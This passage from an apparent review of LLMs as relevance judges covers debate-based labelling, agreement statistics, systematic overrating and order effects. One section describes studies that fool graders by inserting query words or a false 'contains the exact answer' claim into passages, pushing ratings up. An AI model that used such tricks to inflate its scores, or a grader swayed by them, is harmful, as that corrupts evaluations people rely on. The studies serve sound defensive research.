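When the two graders agree on a wrong label, no person sees the pair. Ban and colleagues measured how often this happens by taking 651 pairs on which the graders had agreed in the first round and making them continue for five rounds. The agreed label was wrong for 5.0% of the pairs after round one, 3.9% after round two and 5.0% to 5.1% after each later round. The graders still agreed on about 96% of the pairs throughout, so stable agreement is weak evidence that a label is correct. DREAM normally stops at the first agreement, so it misses the mistakes that a second round would correct.

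Debate can also remove useful disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from different providers judged 600 pieces of code, first independently and then after reading one another's verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces for which every response was readable, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% in one round, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Of the individual verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved to the majority view the model had just seen.

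Persuasion explains little of the rise in unanimity. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without showing them any other verdicts, about 80% of the rise still occurred. Before the debate, at least one model had dissented on two thirds of the panel's wrong decisions, but after three rounds every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu therefore recommends checking a panel's verdicts before its members see one another's answers or reconsider their own.

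The experiment was about code, and its models started with a majority to follow. DREAM's two graders start evenly split, which may protect them from some of this pressure. But Shu's result favours the simpler method of having different models label each pair independently and sending the pairs they disagree on to people without a debate. Ban and colleagues did not compare DREAM with this method.

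Shu also found that unreadable responses were more common on difficult items. The panel had split four to three on 31% of the 277 items that dropped out in the first debate round because of such responses, compared with 4% of the items that remained. Dropping unreadable responses, or recording them as 0 as Farzi and Dietz's parser did, therefore hides some of the pairs that most need a person to judge them.

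### The debate record as help for annotators

Ban and colleagues gave the disputed pairs to crowd workers and compared those who saw the debate record with those who did not. Three workers labelled each pair, and the majority decided its label.

| Material | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | Irrelevant rejected | Relevant accepted | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair and reference answers | 0.50 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 87.3% |
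| The same, with the debate record | 0.62 | 89.3% | 94.6% | 92.0% |

The rise in accuracy is more convincing than the higher agreement, which would be weak evidence alone because workers who read the same arguments may make the same mistakes. A debate record contains an argument for each label, so it should anchor reviewers less than the single proposed label in JurisTCU. In a 2024 trial at TREC, by contrast, having people review machine labels brought no clear benefit.

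These accuracy figures measure agreement with expert labels, but Ban and colleagues also gave the experts arguments for and against each passage, written by a smaller Llama model, to help them decide. Workers who read a Llama debate may agree with the experts partly because both groups read the same kind of argument.

### BRIDGE and the human work for 10,000 pairs

Ban and colleagues used DREAM to build BRIDGE, a revised benchmark with 3,657 queries from the same seven datasets. They collected the top ten passages from each of 25 search systems, filtered them and labelled the remaining 116,622 pairs. The graders agreed on about 90% of the pairs in the first round and another 7% in the second. Crowd workers labelled the last 4,056 for about $506.

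This added 29,824 relevant passages to the 6,976 listed in the original datasets, and 20 of the 25 systems changed rank. Systems that use a language model to rewrite the query before a word-matching search gained the most. However, the test results suggest that many of the additions are wrong. At least 80,000 pairs were labelled "irrelevant". If DREAM rejects 92% of irrelevant passages, it must have accepted about 7,000 other irrelevant ones, nearly a quarter of the new relevant labels.

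For a new project with 10,000 pairs, a 3.5% escalation rate would leave this much work for people, at the half minute per judgment that Ban and colleagues assume:

| | People judge everything | DREAM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that people see | 10,000 | 350 |
| Judgments, with three workers per pair | 30,000 | 1,050 |
| Working time | 250 hours | 8.75 hours |

The rate ranged from 1.3% to 4.4% across the seven datasets in BRIDGE, which would mean 130 to 440 pairs out of 10,000. Reading a debate record may also take longer than half a minute.

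Ban and colleagues describe DREAM as 200 times cheaper than crowd workers, but they compare only the cost of the model calls, about $5 for 10,000 pairs, with $1,000 for human labels. Having people label the 350 disputed pairs at BRIDGE's rate of about 12.5 cents each would add $44, bringing the total to about $49, or one twentieth of the cost of using only crowd workers. At a false-consensus rate of 5%, about 480 of the 9,650 pairs that nobody checks would have wrong labels, which is more than the number of pairs that people see.

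## How closely machine labels match human ones

However a team prompts or combines its graders, nobody will read most of the pairs, so the team needs to estimate how often the machine labels are wrong. Teams usually do this by having people label a sample and comparing those labels with the machine's. The estimate depends heavily on how the team draws the sample and whose labels it treats as correct.

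### Running the check

A sound check has four steps:

1. Draw a stratified sample, which means taking a set number of pairs from each grade so that rare grades are well represented. A new collection has no human grades to sort by, but the team can sort by the model's labels instead.
2. Have people label the sample without seeing the machine's labels. If two people label each pair, the team also gets a human baseline.
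3. Try several prompts or models on half of the sample and keep the best one.
4. Run the winner on the other half and report the full confusion matrix, which counts every combination of human and machine label.

A single agreement score leaves out too much to replace the confusion matrix. With the best prompt in the 32-prompt experiment by Thomas and colleagues, GPT-4 labelled 44% of the sample not relevant, while the TREC assessors labelled 33% not relevant. The assessors agreed with 94% of GPT-4's "relevant" labels but only 68% of its "not relevant" labels. About four in five of its errors were therefore relevant pages that it missed, which can't be inferred from the kappa of 0.64.

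A prompt may score best on a sample partly by luck. To check for this, Thomas and colleagues split their 3,000 pairs at random into two halves, picked the best of the 32 prompts on one half and compared it with the plain prompt on the other. They did this 1,000 times, and the chosen prompt beat the plain one every time. The same prompt was chosen in 829 of the splits. They then repeated the test with 42 paraphrases of that prompt. The paraphrase that did best on one half beat the original wording on the other half in 989 of 1,000 splits.

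Choosing a prompt by its score is fairly safe, at least for the same queries. The plain prompt was easy to beat because its kappa was only 0.38, but the paraphrases did nearly as well against a stronger baseline. A bigger limitation is that the splits divided documents, not topics. With about 12 documents per topic in the sample, nearly every topic was in both halves, so the test doesn't show whether the chosen prompt would also be best for new queries. A team that plans to label new queries should keep all the documents for a query in the same half.

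### How a balanced sample changes kappa

The TREC-Robust pool contains 1,031 highly relevant, 16,381 relevant and 293,998 irrelevant pairs, so 5.6% are relevant or highly relevant. The sample has 1,000 of each, which raises that share to two thirds. Each irrelevant pair in the sample represents 294 pairs in the pool, while each highly relevant one represents about one. To estimate agreement on the whole pool, the team has to multiply the counts in the confusion matrix by these weights.

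GPT-4 labelled 80% of the relevant pages and 10% of the irrelevant pages in the sample as relevant. At those rates, it would label about 13,900 relevant and 29,400 irrelevant pages from the pool as relevant. Only about a third of its "relevant" labels would be correct, compared with 94% in the sample, and kappa would be about 0.4.

The correction can even reverse a comparison. Keller and colleagues ran eleven open models on this sample with the same prompt, and the best had a kappa of 0.80. The other figures in the right-hand column are estimates based on that model's rounded error rate and share of "relevant" labels.

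| | GPT-4 | Best open model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant pages accepted | 80% | 96% |
| Irrelevant pages wrongly accepted | 10% | 19% |
| Kappa on the balanced sample | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Estimated kappa on the whole pool | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| "Relevant" labels that are correct, whole pool | 32% | 23% |

The open model misses far fewer relevant pages, which matters a lot when two thirds of the pages are relevant. It also wrongly accepts almost twice as many irrelevant pages, and these make up most of the errors in the pool. Both pool estimates are probably slightly too high because they assume that the models recognise all relevant pages equally well, but half of the relevant pages in the sample are highly relevant, compared with 6% in the pool.

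The weights also magnify sampling error. GPT-4's 10% error rate on irrelevant pages is based on about 100 mistakes, which gives it a margin of error of about two percentage points. Within that margin, the estimated kappa ranges from 0.37 to 0.46. A team that mainly cares about the whole pool should therefore sample many more irrelevant pairs than relevant ones.

### The 2023 pilot

Faggioli and colleagues ran one of the first tests in January and February 2023, with GPT-3.5 and YouChat, a chatbot built into a search engine. They used simple prompts and did not tune them.

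| Pairs | GPT-3.5 | YouChat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TREC-8, half of them relevant | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Deep Learning 2021, 100 of each grade | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Deep Learning 2021, all 10,828 judged pairs | 0.26 | n/a |

In the last row, GPT-3.5 used the four TREC grades, with five worked examples in the prompt, and the researchers then converted its labels to binary ones. Kappa on all four grades, calculated from their matrix, is 0.22. The fall from 0.40 to 0.26 may partly reflect the move from a balanced sample to the whole pool, but the prompt and the scale also changed.

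GPT-3.5 was too strict. It accepted only 47% of the documents that TREC-8 assessors had judged relevant, and on the full Deep Learning pool it labelled 25% of the passages relevant, while the assessors labelled 32%. These results are now mostly of historical interest. A year later, GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt had kappas of 0.42 to 0.50 with the assessors on yes/no labels from the Deep Learning collections.

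### Bing's comparison with real searchers

Bing can test its graders against gold labels from real searchers. Employees and contractors tag results as good, neutral or bad during their normal searches, and members of the public send feedback. From these tags, Thomas and colleagues built about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the searcher preferred one to the other, covering about ten languages and fifty countries. A grader is right about a pair if it scores the preferred result higher.

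| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |
| Employees | +24% | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | n/a | 1 |

This is the strongest evidence that a model can label better than people guessing at someone else's need, because the searchers themselves supplied the labels used as the standard. The margin over employees is small, though. If the percentages are ratios, GPT-4 was about 3% more accurate than employees, and typical crowd workers were right at most 78% of the time, since otherwise GPT-4's accuracy would exceed 100%. Thomas and colleagues did not publish the absolute accuracies, margins of error or prompt.

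The test conditions also favoured the model. Bing uses searchers' labels to select its models and prompts, so GPT-4 had a prompt chosen for agreement with this kind of label. The test queries also came with descriptions of what the searcher wanted. Ordinary queries lack these descriptions, and Thomas and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate without them.

Bing has trained assessors relabel a stratified sample every week, and a team investigates any change in how often or in what way they disagree with the model. Large changes are rare, and the team sides with the model about as often as with the assessors. The system also relabels a fixed set of queries repeatedly, so a sudden change in the labels points to a fault. As the models improved, Bing had to build harder sets of searcher labels to tell good graders apart.

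### The LLMJudge challenge

Public comparisons of many graders on the same pairs are more useful to outsiders. In *Judging the Judges*, Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025) released 42 sets of labels from the LLMJudge contest. Eight teams took part, and the organisers produced nine of the sets as baselines. The test had 4,423 pairs from 25 queries of the Deep Learning 2023 collection.

| Grades that count as relevant | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa |
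| --- | --- | --- |
| No cut-off (all four grades) | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| 3 only | −0.01 | 0.32 |

Kendall's tau between the system rankings based on human labels and those based on machine labels ranged from 0.83 to 0.95. Even the sets of machine labels with very low kappas produced roughly the same order of systems as the human labels.

GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt scored highest on the four-grade scale, at 0.286. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human labels from earlier years of the same track, scored 0.282. The choice of model mattered in the organisers' runs, where their version of the Thomas prompt scored 0.12 and 0.17 with two versions of GPT-3.5 and 0.23 with GPT-4.

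The top score of 0.29 is higher than the 0.11 to 0.19 agreement between the new human annotators of Deep Learning 2019 and NIST on four grades, though the comparison is loose because their sample was different. Language models wrote ten of the 25 LLMJudge queries, so those queries have no original searcher who could settle a disagreement about relevance.

The contest also shows why a random half of the same data can be too easy a test. Teams could tune their graders on a development set with 25 other queries from the same collection, but assessors had graded 62% of its pairs irrelevant, compared with 45% in the test set. Two teams trained a Llama model on labels from earlier years, with and without the development labels. Adding the development labels lowered kappa from 0.28 to 0.26 for one team and from 0.18 to 0.15 for the other, possibly because they trained the models to grade too strictly.

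### Re-judging the TREC Podcast Track

When a model and an assessor disagree, the assessor may be wrong. Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, looked for such cases by having GPT-4o and four smaller open models relabel 18,284 topic-document pairs from 2020 and 2021. The documents are two-minute segments of podcast transcripts, which contain speech-recognition errors and may start mid-sentence. One assessor per topic had made the original judgments, with access to the audio and the surrounding text.

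The models agreed with the assessors much less in 2021 than in 2020. On 2.5% of the 2020 pairs, the assessor gave a 0 and all five models gave at least a 2. In 2021, this happened on 11.4% of pairs. The reverse, where the models gave a 0 and the assessor gave a 2 or 3, happened on only 39 pairs in both years combined. Tau between the human and machine rankings of systems was 0.79 to 0.85 for 2020 and 0.41 to 0.62 for 2021.

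Mansour and colleagues then took the 826 pairs on which the assessor's grade and the models' majority grade were at opposite ends of the 0 to 3 scale, so that one was 0 and the other 3. They drew 22 of these pairs at random, and three senior search researchers graded them independently. The table shows agreement by Krippendorff's alpha, where a negative value means systematic disagreement.

| | With the other two experts | With the models' majority | With the TREC assessors |
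| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert 1 | 0.67 and 0.73 | 0.71 | −0.66 |
| Expert 2 | 0.67 and 0.82 | 0.86 | −0.77 |
| Expert 3 | 0.73 and 0.82 | 0.77 | −0.55 |

The experts clearly agreed with the models more often than with the assessors. But the strongly negative values are partly due to how the pairs were selected. The assessors and the models had given every pair labels at opposite ends of the scale, so an expert who agreed with one side had to disagree with the other.

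The result suggests only that in the sharpest conflicts (826 pairs, about 4.5% of the total), the original label is more likely to be wrong than the models' label. Even that is uncertain, because the experts judged only 22 of these pairs. If they had sided with the models on all 22, the assessors could still be right on up to about 13% of the 826, at 95% confidence.

A test on only the most extreme conflicts between an assessor and the models can't show that the models are more accurate overall. A lone assessor can end up three grades off by misreading one transcript, while a majority of five models makes a chance mistake of that size much less often. The most extreme conflicts therefore tend to be the assessor's slips, and a majority of five people would also do well in such a test. The test also leaves out smaller errors, so the models could be one grade too high on thousands of other pairs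 without affecting the result. An overall comparison would need experts to grade a random sample of all the pairs, including those where the assessor and the models agree.

Most of the sharp conflicts probably come from 2021, and Mansour and colleagues suspect that year's labels are unstable. The finding may therefore reflect a problem with the 2021 judging more than the general reliability of TREC assessors.

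### Images and other languages

Agreement on English text doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (Beňová, Gregor and Šimko, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on image search, where they had to decide whether a caption fully fits an image. On the paper's main collection, o3, a reasoning model, had a kappa of 0.65 to 0.66 with the human labels, and GPT-4o had 0.46 to 0.51. These figures exclude the 7% to 14% of items for which GPT-4o gave no readable label.

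On a second collection, COCO, o3's kappa with an expert was again 0.66, but o3 missed 35% of the correct matches, up from 20% on the main collection. With the same prompt, it was stricter on COCO relative to the human labels. The COCO check covered only 24 queries, so these rates are rough.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* reports quadratic weighted kappas of 0.52 to 0.82 between Jev's labels and the reference labels across four collections. At least 94% of Jev's labels were within one grade of the reference, but on a three-grade scale this shows only that Jev rarely confused the lowest grade with the highest. Experts produced the reference labels for two of the collections and language models produced them for the other two, so the kappa range mixes agreement with people and agreement with other models.

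*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of model judges for all kinds of text, lists studies that never compared the model's judgments with human ones. It also describes a study that relied on an agreement figure from an English benchmark. A team working in another language needs its own sample of human labels, because agreement measured in English doesn't establish how well the model judges text in that language.

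### When several people supply the human label

Researchers often combine several people's labels into one by taking the majority or median. The pooled label can make both single models and ensembles look better than they are.

Suppose three people each label 80% of yes/no pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them agree on 68% of pairs. Their majority label is right on about 90%, so a model that is also right 80% of the time agrees with the majority on about 74%. The model seems to agree with people better than they agree with one another, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fair comparison would measure both the model and an individual person against a pooled label.

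He, Shan and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on three sets of human ratings from software engineering in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. They held out each rater in turn and measured how well that person's ratings agreed with the median of the others. They also grouped the items by how closely the raters had agreed. The table shows some of the results, in Krippendorff's alpha.

| Items | Model with pooled label | People with each other | Held-out person with the others' pooled label |
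| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readability of code, all 124 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Whether a message explains a code change, all 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| The same, 85 unanimous items | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, 200 most disputed items | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Adequacy of summaries of Java code, 23 most disputed items | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Most of the model's apparent lead over people in the first two rows disappears in a fair comparison on the 200 disputed messages, and the remaining 0.06 is not statistically significant. The model did far worse than people on the unanimous items, where the right answer is least in doubt.

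The model's lead in the last row remains under the fairer comparison, but He and colleagues found another cause for it. Some disagreement between raters is chance. Selecting the items on which raters disagreed most guarantees low agreement between them, while the model's ratings play no part in the selection. To test this, He and colleagues put a held-out person in the model's place and used the other two raters' disagreement to choose the disputed items. That person "beat" the others by 0.48, while the model, scored the same way, beat them by 0.26. The model's apparent advantage is therefore not evidence that it is better than people on hard cases.

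Newer models did not change the picture. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement over the older judges.

Pooling affects agreement on relevance labels in the same way, as the image-search study shows. Three people labelled part of that collection, and kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.64 to 0.68. Kappa between o3 and each person was lower, at 0.57 to 0.61. Its kappa with their majority label was 0.65, so o3 fell within the human range only when compared with the pooled labels. Beňová and colleagues conclude that o3 comes close to an additional annotator but can't simply replace one.

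The gaps may differ in size for relevance judging, which is a different task from rating the quality of code summaries. Most TREC collections also have one assessor per topic, so there is no label combined from several people's ratings that could inflate the model's apparent agreement. But a single set of labels can't show which pairs people would dispute. *NormasTCU* has labels from several auditors, and the models agreed with the auditors less than the auditors agreed with one another.

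For teams that want one number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It is 0 for a grader that picks grades at random and 1 for a grader as close to the human raters as they are to each other. For each item, H is the average gap between two people's grades, M is the average gap between the model and a person, and R is the average gap between a random grader and a person. Then

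weight = max(0, R − H), and HCA = Σ weight × (R − M) / Σ weight × (R − H)

Here is how it would work for three query-document pairs with three assessors each, if the random grader picks each grade from 0 to 3 equally often:

| Assessors' grades | Model's grade | H | M | R | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0 |

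HCA is 0.97/2.36, or 0.41. The unanimous pair has most of the weight, so the model's error there lowers the score a lot. The third pair doesn't count because the assessors are further from each other than a random grader would be from them, so their grades can't be used to judge whether the model's 2 is a good label.

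## Systematic errors in machine labels

Averaging over several runs or graders reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For example, a model may give an irrelevant passage a grade of 1 in every run because the passage repeats the words of the query. Averaging those runs doesn't correct the error, and neither does adding other models that respond to query words in the same way.

A model can grade higher than the assessors on average without favouring high grades, because any error on a passage that deserves a 0 is an overestimate. On Deep Learning 2019, assessors gave 56% of the passages a 0. A grader that picked each grade from 0 to 3 at random would overrate about 55% of the passages, underrate about 20% and grade 0.71 too high on average.

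### Overrating by small open models

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, from the 2026 SIGIR conference on search research, measures overrating in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models graded passages from Deep Learning 2019 and 2020 using variations of UMBRELA's prompt. Each cell gives the 2019 result, then the 2020 result.

| Model | Pairs overrated | Pairs underrated | Mean signed error |
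| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% / 67% | 8% / 5% | +0.74 / +0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 54% / 55% | 10% / 7% | +0.56 / +0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% / 51% | 12% / 8% | +0.56 / +0.69 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 47% / 45% | 10% / 7% | +0.46 / +0.52 |

Most of the errors were small. The models often gave a 1 or a 2 to passages that the assessors had graded 0, but rarely a 3. With yes/no labels, they overrated 19% to 45% of the pairs and underrated 2% to 11%.

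Gemma's mean error on the 2019 collection was close to the random grader's, and its kappa was only 0.11, so some of its overrating probably comes from poor judgment rather than leniency. That explanation fits Qwen less well, because Qwen agreed most closely with the assessors but still overrated more than four times as many pairs as it underrated.

Strict grading by NIST's assessors explains only a little of the gap. The people who re-judged part of the 2019 collection gave higher grades to 13% of the pairs NIST had graded 0, which would be about 7% of all pairs, and otherwise tended to grade lower than NIST.

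### Confidence in wrong labels

The same study recorded the probability that each model assigned to the label it wrote. On the 2019 collection, Qwen's average was 0.977 for passages it correctly labelled relevant and 0.976 for those it wrongly labelled relevant. The largest gap was Llama's on the 2020 collection, 0.908 against 0.870.

The researchers conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of a reliable label, but their averages don't fully support this. If nearly all the probabilities lie between 0.95 and 1, the difference between 0.96 and 0.99 could separate many wrong labels from right ones while barely changing the average. LARA's results suggest that a model's probabilities contain information once calibrated with human labels. But a fixed rule, such as sending every label below 0.9 to a person, would probably miss most of these models' mistakes.

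### Query words and claims of relevance

One cause of overrating is that models respond to query words in a passage even when the passage doesn't answer the query. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling* with nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI. The article extends their 2024 conference paper, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest is GPT-4o.

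They first compared labels on 4,222 passages from Deep Learning 2021 and 2022. The irrelevant passages that GPT-4o wrongly accepted contained 81% of the query's words on average, while those it correctly rejected contained 71%. The difference was significant for all nine models. The words may not have caused the errors, since passages with more query words also tend to be closer to the topic and harder to judge.

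The researchers therefore added query words to passages that should get a 0. They used two kinds of passage:

- Nonsense passages, made of 100 words drawn at random from a collection of American English texts.
- Real passages that both NIST and the model under test had labelled irrelevant, with 50 for each combination of model and prompt.

The researchers inserted either the whole query at a random position or its words one by one at separate positions, in both nonsense and real passages. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave a label of 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query. It did so less often with the other two prompts, one of which asked for an explanation while the other adapted the Thomas template. Insertion raised GPT-4's label more often in the real passages, but usually only to 1. Most of the other models also made such errors. GPT-4o was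 highly resistant, especially with the nonsense passages.

The same model had given the real passages a label of 0 before the change, so the insertion probably caused any increase. A control that inserted a query from an unrelated topic would make this more certain, because it would show how often any odd sentence changes the label.

Another test began each passage with the claim that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer, which is UMBRELA's definition of a 3. This misled the models less than adding query words did. All the large models except Cohere's Command-R+ still gave every nonsense passage a 0, and their errors on real passages were fairly small. Claude 3 Haiku's result is hard to interpret because about half of its responses to the nonsense passages were unreadable.

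Graders with a higher kappa tended to make fewer of these errors, but the relationship was loose (correlations of −0.68 for query words and −0.58 for the claim). The simplest prompt did well on kappa but badly on both tests, so a team that chose its prompt by kappa alone could pick one that is easy to manipulate. The conference paper also cites evidence that matching words influence human assessors too.

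*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* separates the effect of the words from that of their meaning. The researchers put one of three sentences at the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had labelled irrelevant. For "do goldfish grow", the three were:

- an answer without the query's words, about orange cyprinids that keep increasing in size
- a sentence that mentions "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping, without answering anything
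- the query itself.

The query alone led Gemma to give most of the passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. With the sentence about word grouping, Qwen mostly kept its label at 0, but Gemma's labels were about as high as with a real answer.

When a sentence with the real answer was placed in front of an irrelevant passage, most models gave the result a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. On UMBRELA's scale, 2 is the correct label for a passage whose answer is hidden among other material. Only the labels below 2 therefore support the researchers' interpretation that the models fail to recognise relevance without matching words.

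### Passage length

The same researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and expand passages without changing their meaning, and also rewrite them in the active and passive voice. All four models gave the shorter versions lower labels. Longer versions got higher labels if the original label was low, but sometimes got lower ones if it was high. Voice made almost no difference.

The drop for shorter passages is the clearer result, though a summary can leave out the detail that answers the query. Gemini also checked its own rewrites for changes in meaning, which is a weak safeguard. The mixed result for longer passages could partly result from sorting them by the model's first label. Passages first labelled 0 can only move up and those labelled 3 can only move down, so any rewriting that makes the labels less stable would produce some of this pattern.

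Length had little effect in two other studies. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the length of a median-length prompt changed GPT-4's signed error by between −0.05 and +0.06 of a grade, depending on the prompt's features. Alaofi and colleagues lengthened their nonsense passages to 200 and 400 words and found no consistent effect, except that GPT-4 made more errors on the longer ones. The rewriting test isolates length better because it compares versions of the same passage, but it used much smaller models.

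### Strict in one study, lenient in another

Alaofi and colleagues conclude that "not relevant" labels are more reliable than "relevant" ones. The table shows some of their results at TREC's cut-off, with which the assessors labelled 33% of the passages relevant.

| Grader | Labelled relevant | "Relevant" labels that are correct | "Not relevant" labels that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
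| GPT-4, asked for an explanation | 31% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-4, adapted Thomas prompt | 57% | 53% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, adapted Thomas prompt | 41% | 63% | 88% |
| Claude 3 Opus, adapted Thomas prompt | 71% | 44% | 94% |

Leniency explains Claude's result. By these figures, it accepted about 59% of the irrelevant passages, so the ones it rejected were mostly clear cases. GPT-4o leaned in neither direction, missing about 22% of the relevant passages and wrongly accepting about 23% of the irrelevant ones. Its "relevant" labels were less reliable than its "irrelevant" labels because the sample had twice as many irrelevant passages as relevant ones, which gave it more chances to wrongly accept a passage.

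Thomas and colleagues found the reverse. Their GPT-4 grader was stricter than the assessors, and its "relevant" labels were more reliable than its "not relevant" labels. But two thirds of their sample was relevant. The next table shows estimates of how each grader would do on the other study's mix of passages if its error rates stayed the same.

| Grader | Share of the sample that is relevant | Labelled relevant | "Relevant" labels that are correct | "Not relevant" labels that are correct |
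| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 in Thomas and colleagues | 67% (actual) | 56% | 94% | 68% |
| The same | 33% | 33% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4o in Alaofi and colleagues | 33% (actual) | 41% | 63% | 88% |
| The same | 67% | 60% | 87% | 64% |

Changing only the proportion of relevant documents reverses which label is more reliable, and it can also reverse the apparent direction of the bias. The GPT-4 grader that looked strict on the balanced sample would label about 14% of the whole TREC-Robust pool relevant, whereas the assessors labelled 5.6% relevant. Which label to trust more therefore depends on how common relevant documents are. They are rare in most pools, so "not relevant" is usually the more reliable label.

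The mix doesn't explain everything. With the adapted Thomas prompt, GPT-4 wrongly accepted about 40% of the irrelevant passages in the study by Alaofi and colleagues, compared with 10% on TREC-Robust. The adapted prompt lacked the description and narrative. The passages were harder to reject because they came from the top ten results of seven search systems, and those that only touched on the topic counted as irrelevant. The two studies also used different versions of GPT-4.

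The effect of the prompt is easier to see within the first table, where the model and the passages stay the same. GPT-4 labelled 31% of the passages relevant with one prompt and 57% with another. It was slightly stricter than the assessors with the first prompt and much more lenient with the second, so whether GPT-4 overrates relevance depends partly on the prompt.

### Larger and newer models

Recent models still give higher relevance grades than human assessors do on the Deep Learning collections. GPT-5.1 did so with and without reasoning, as did all seven non-reasoning models in Zhang and Li's study of politeness. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B made several times as many false positives as false negatives on unaltered passages from 2022. The graders in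 *NormasTCU* also overrated the relevance of Brazilian regulations.

Data from Keller and colleagues show where on the relevance scale a larger model overrates. The table compares gpt-oss-120b's grades with the assessors' grades on Deep Learning 2019. In the last row, the prompt also included a description and narrative written by a model that had seen one relevant and one irrelevant passage.

| Source of the grades | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 or 3 |
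| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessors | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-120b, query only | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b, query, description and narrative | 38% | 45% | 18% |

With the query alone, the model gave far too few 0s and far too many 1s, but the share it graded 2 or 3 was nearly right. Most of its overrating therefore doesn't affect the totals at TREC's cut-off between 1 and 2, although individual labels can still be wrong. With the description and narrative, it became too strict at that cut-off while still giving too few 0s, a combination that can't be seen in a single mean signed error. On the 2020 collection, the query-only version was also too lenient at the cut-off, with 21% of its grades at 2 or 3 compared with the assessors' 15%.

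The same model labelled 43% of the balanced TREC-Robust sample "not relevant" (0), while the assessors gave that label to a third. Keller and colleagues ran eleven open models on that sample with the Thomas prompt, and nine of them also used "not relevant" more often than the assessors did. These models are much newer than GPT-4, so the strictness that Thomas and colleagues saw was not unique to GPT-4.

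### Order effects

A model that compares two documents may choose differently when their order is swapped. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* tested this by sampling up to 60 pairs of passages per query, in which human assessors had graded one passage more relevant than the other. The models saw each pair in both orders and had to choose one passage each time.

Swapping the order of the two passages changed the model's choice in 24% to 45% of pairs, according to the published figures. The 24%, for Llama on the 2020 collection, looks like a misprint because the model chose consistently on only 70% of pairs, so the range is probably 30% to 45%. When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. When its choice changed, its confidence was above 0.95 in both orders about three quarters of the time.

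The researchers count flips as a form of overrating because the model fails to rank the better passage above the worse one. But a flip shows that the order influenced the choice, not that the model would grade the worse passage too highly.

Order can also matter when a model grades several documents in one prompt. Human assessors tend to grade a document higher after a series of poor ones and lower after a series of good ones, an effect called threshold priming. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested whether personality prompts reduce this effect in models, before their work on personality and label confidence. They used GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 queries:

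1. They chose four or eight target passages that assessors had given the same grade, either 1 or 2.
2. They put four or eight other passages in front of them, all graded 0 in one version and all graded 3 in the other.
3. The model graded the whole batch in both versions.
4. The difference between the targets' average grades in the two versions measured the priming effect.

There were eight set-ups, each combining a batch size with a target grade. The table shows in how many of them adding a personality to the prompt reduced the effect.

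| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low neuroticism | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| High openness | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| High agreeableness | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| High conscientiousness | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No personality helped every model in every set-up. High agreeableness always helped the Llama models but never helped GPT-3.5. The counts don't show how large the improvements were. The eight set-ups share the same queries, so their results are not independent.

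A larger problem is that Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the labels became more accurate. Less priming does not imply greater accuracy, since a grader that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming. In their later experiments, low agreeableness raised kappa and high agreeableness seldom did, so a personality that makes the labels less sensitive to order may not make them more accurate.

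A simpler remedy is to grade one document per call, so that other documents can't influence its grade. A team that needs batches can instead shuffle the documents between rounds, as Korikov and colleagues did. When comparing two documents, a team can run both orders and record a tie if the answers conflict, as Arabzadeh and Clarke did.

### Queries that attract disagreement

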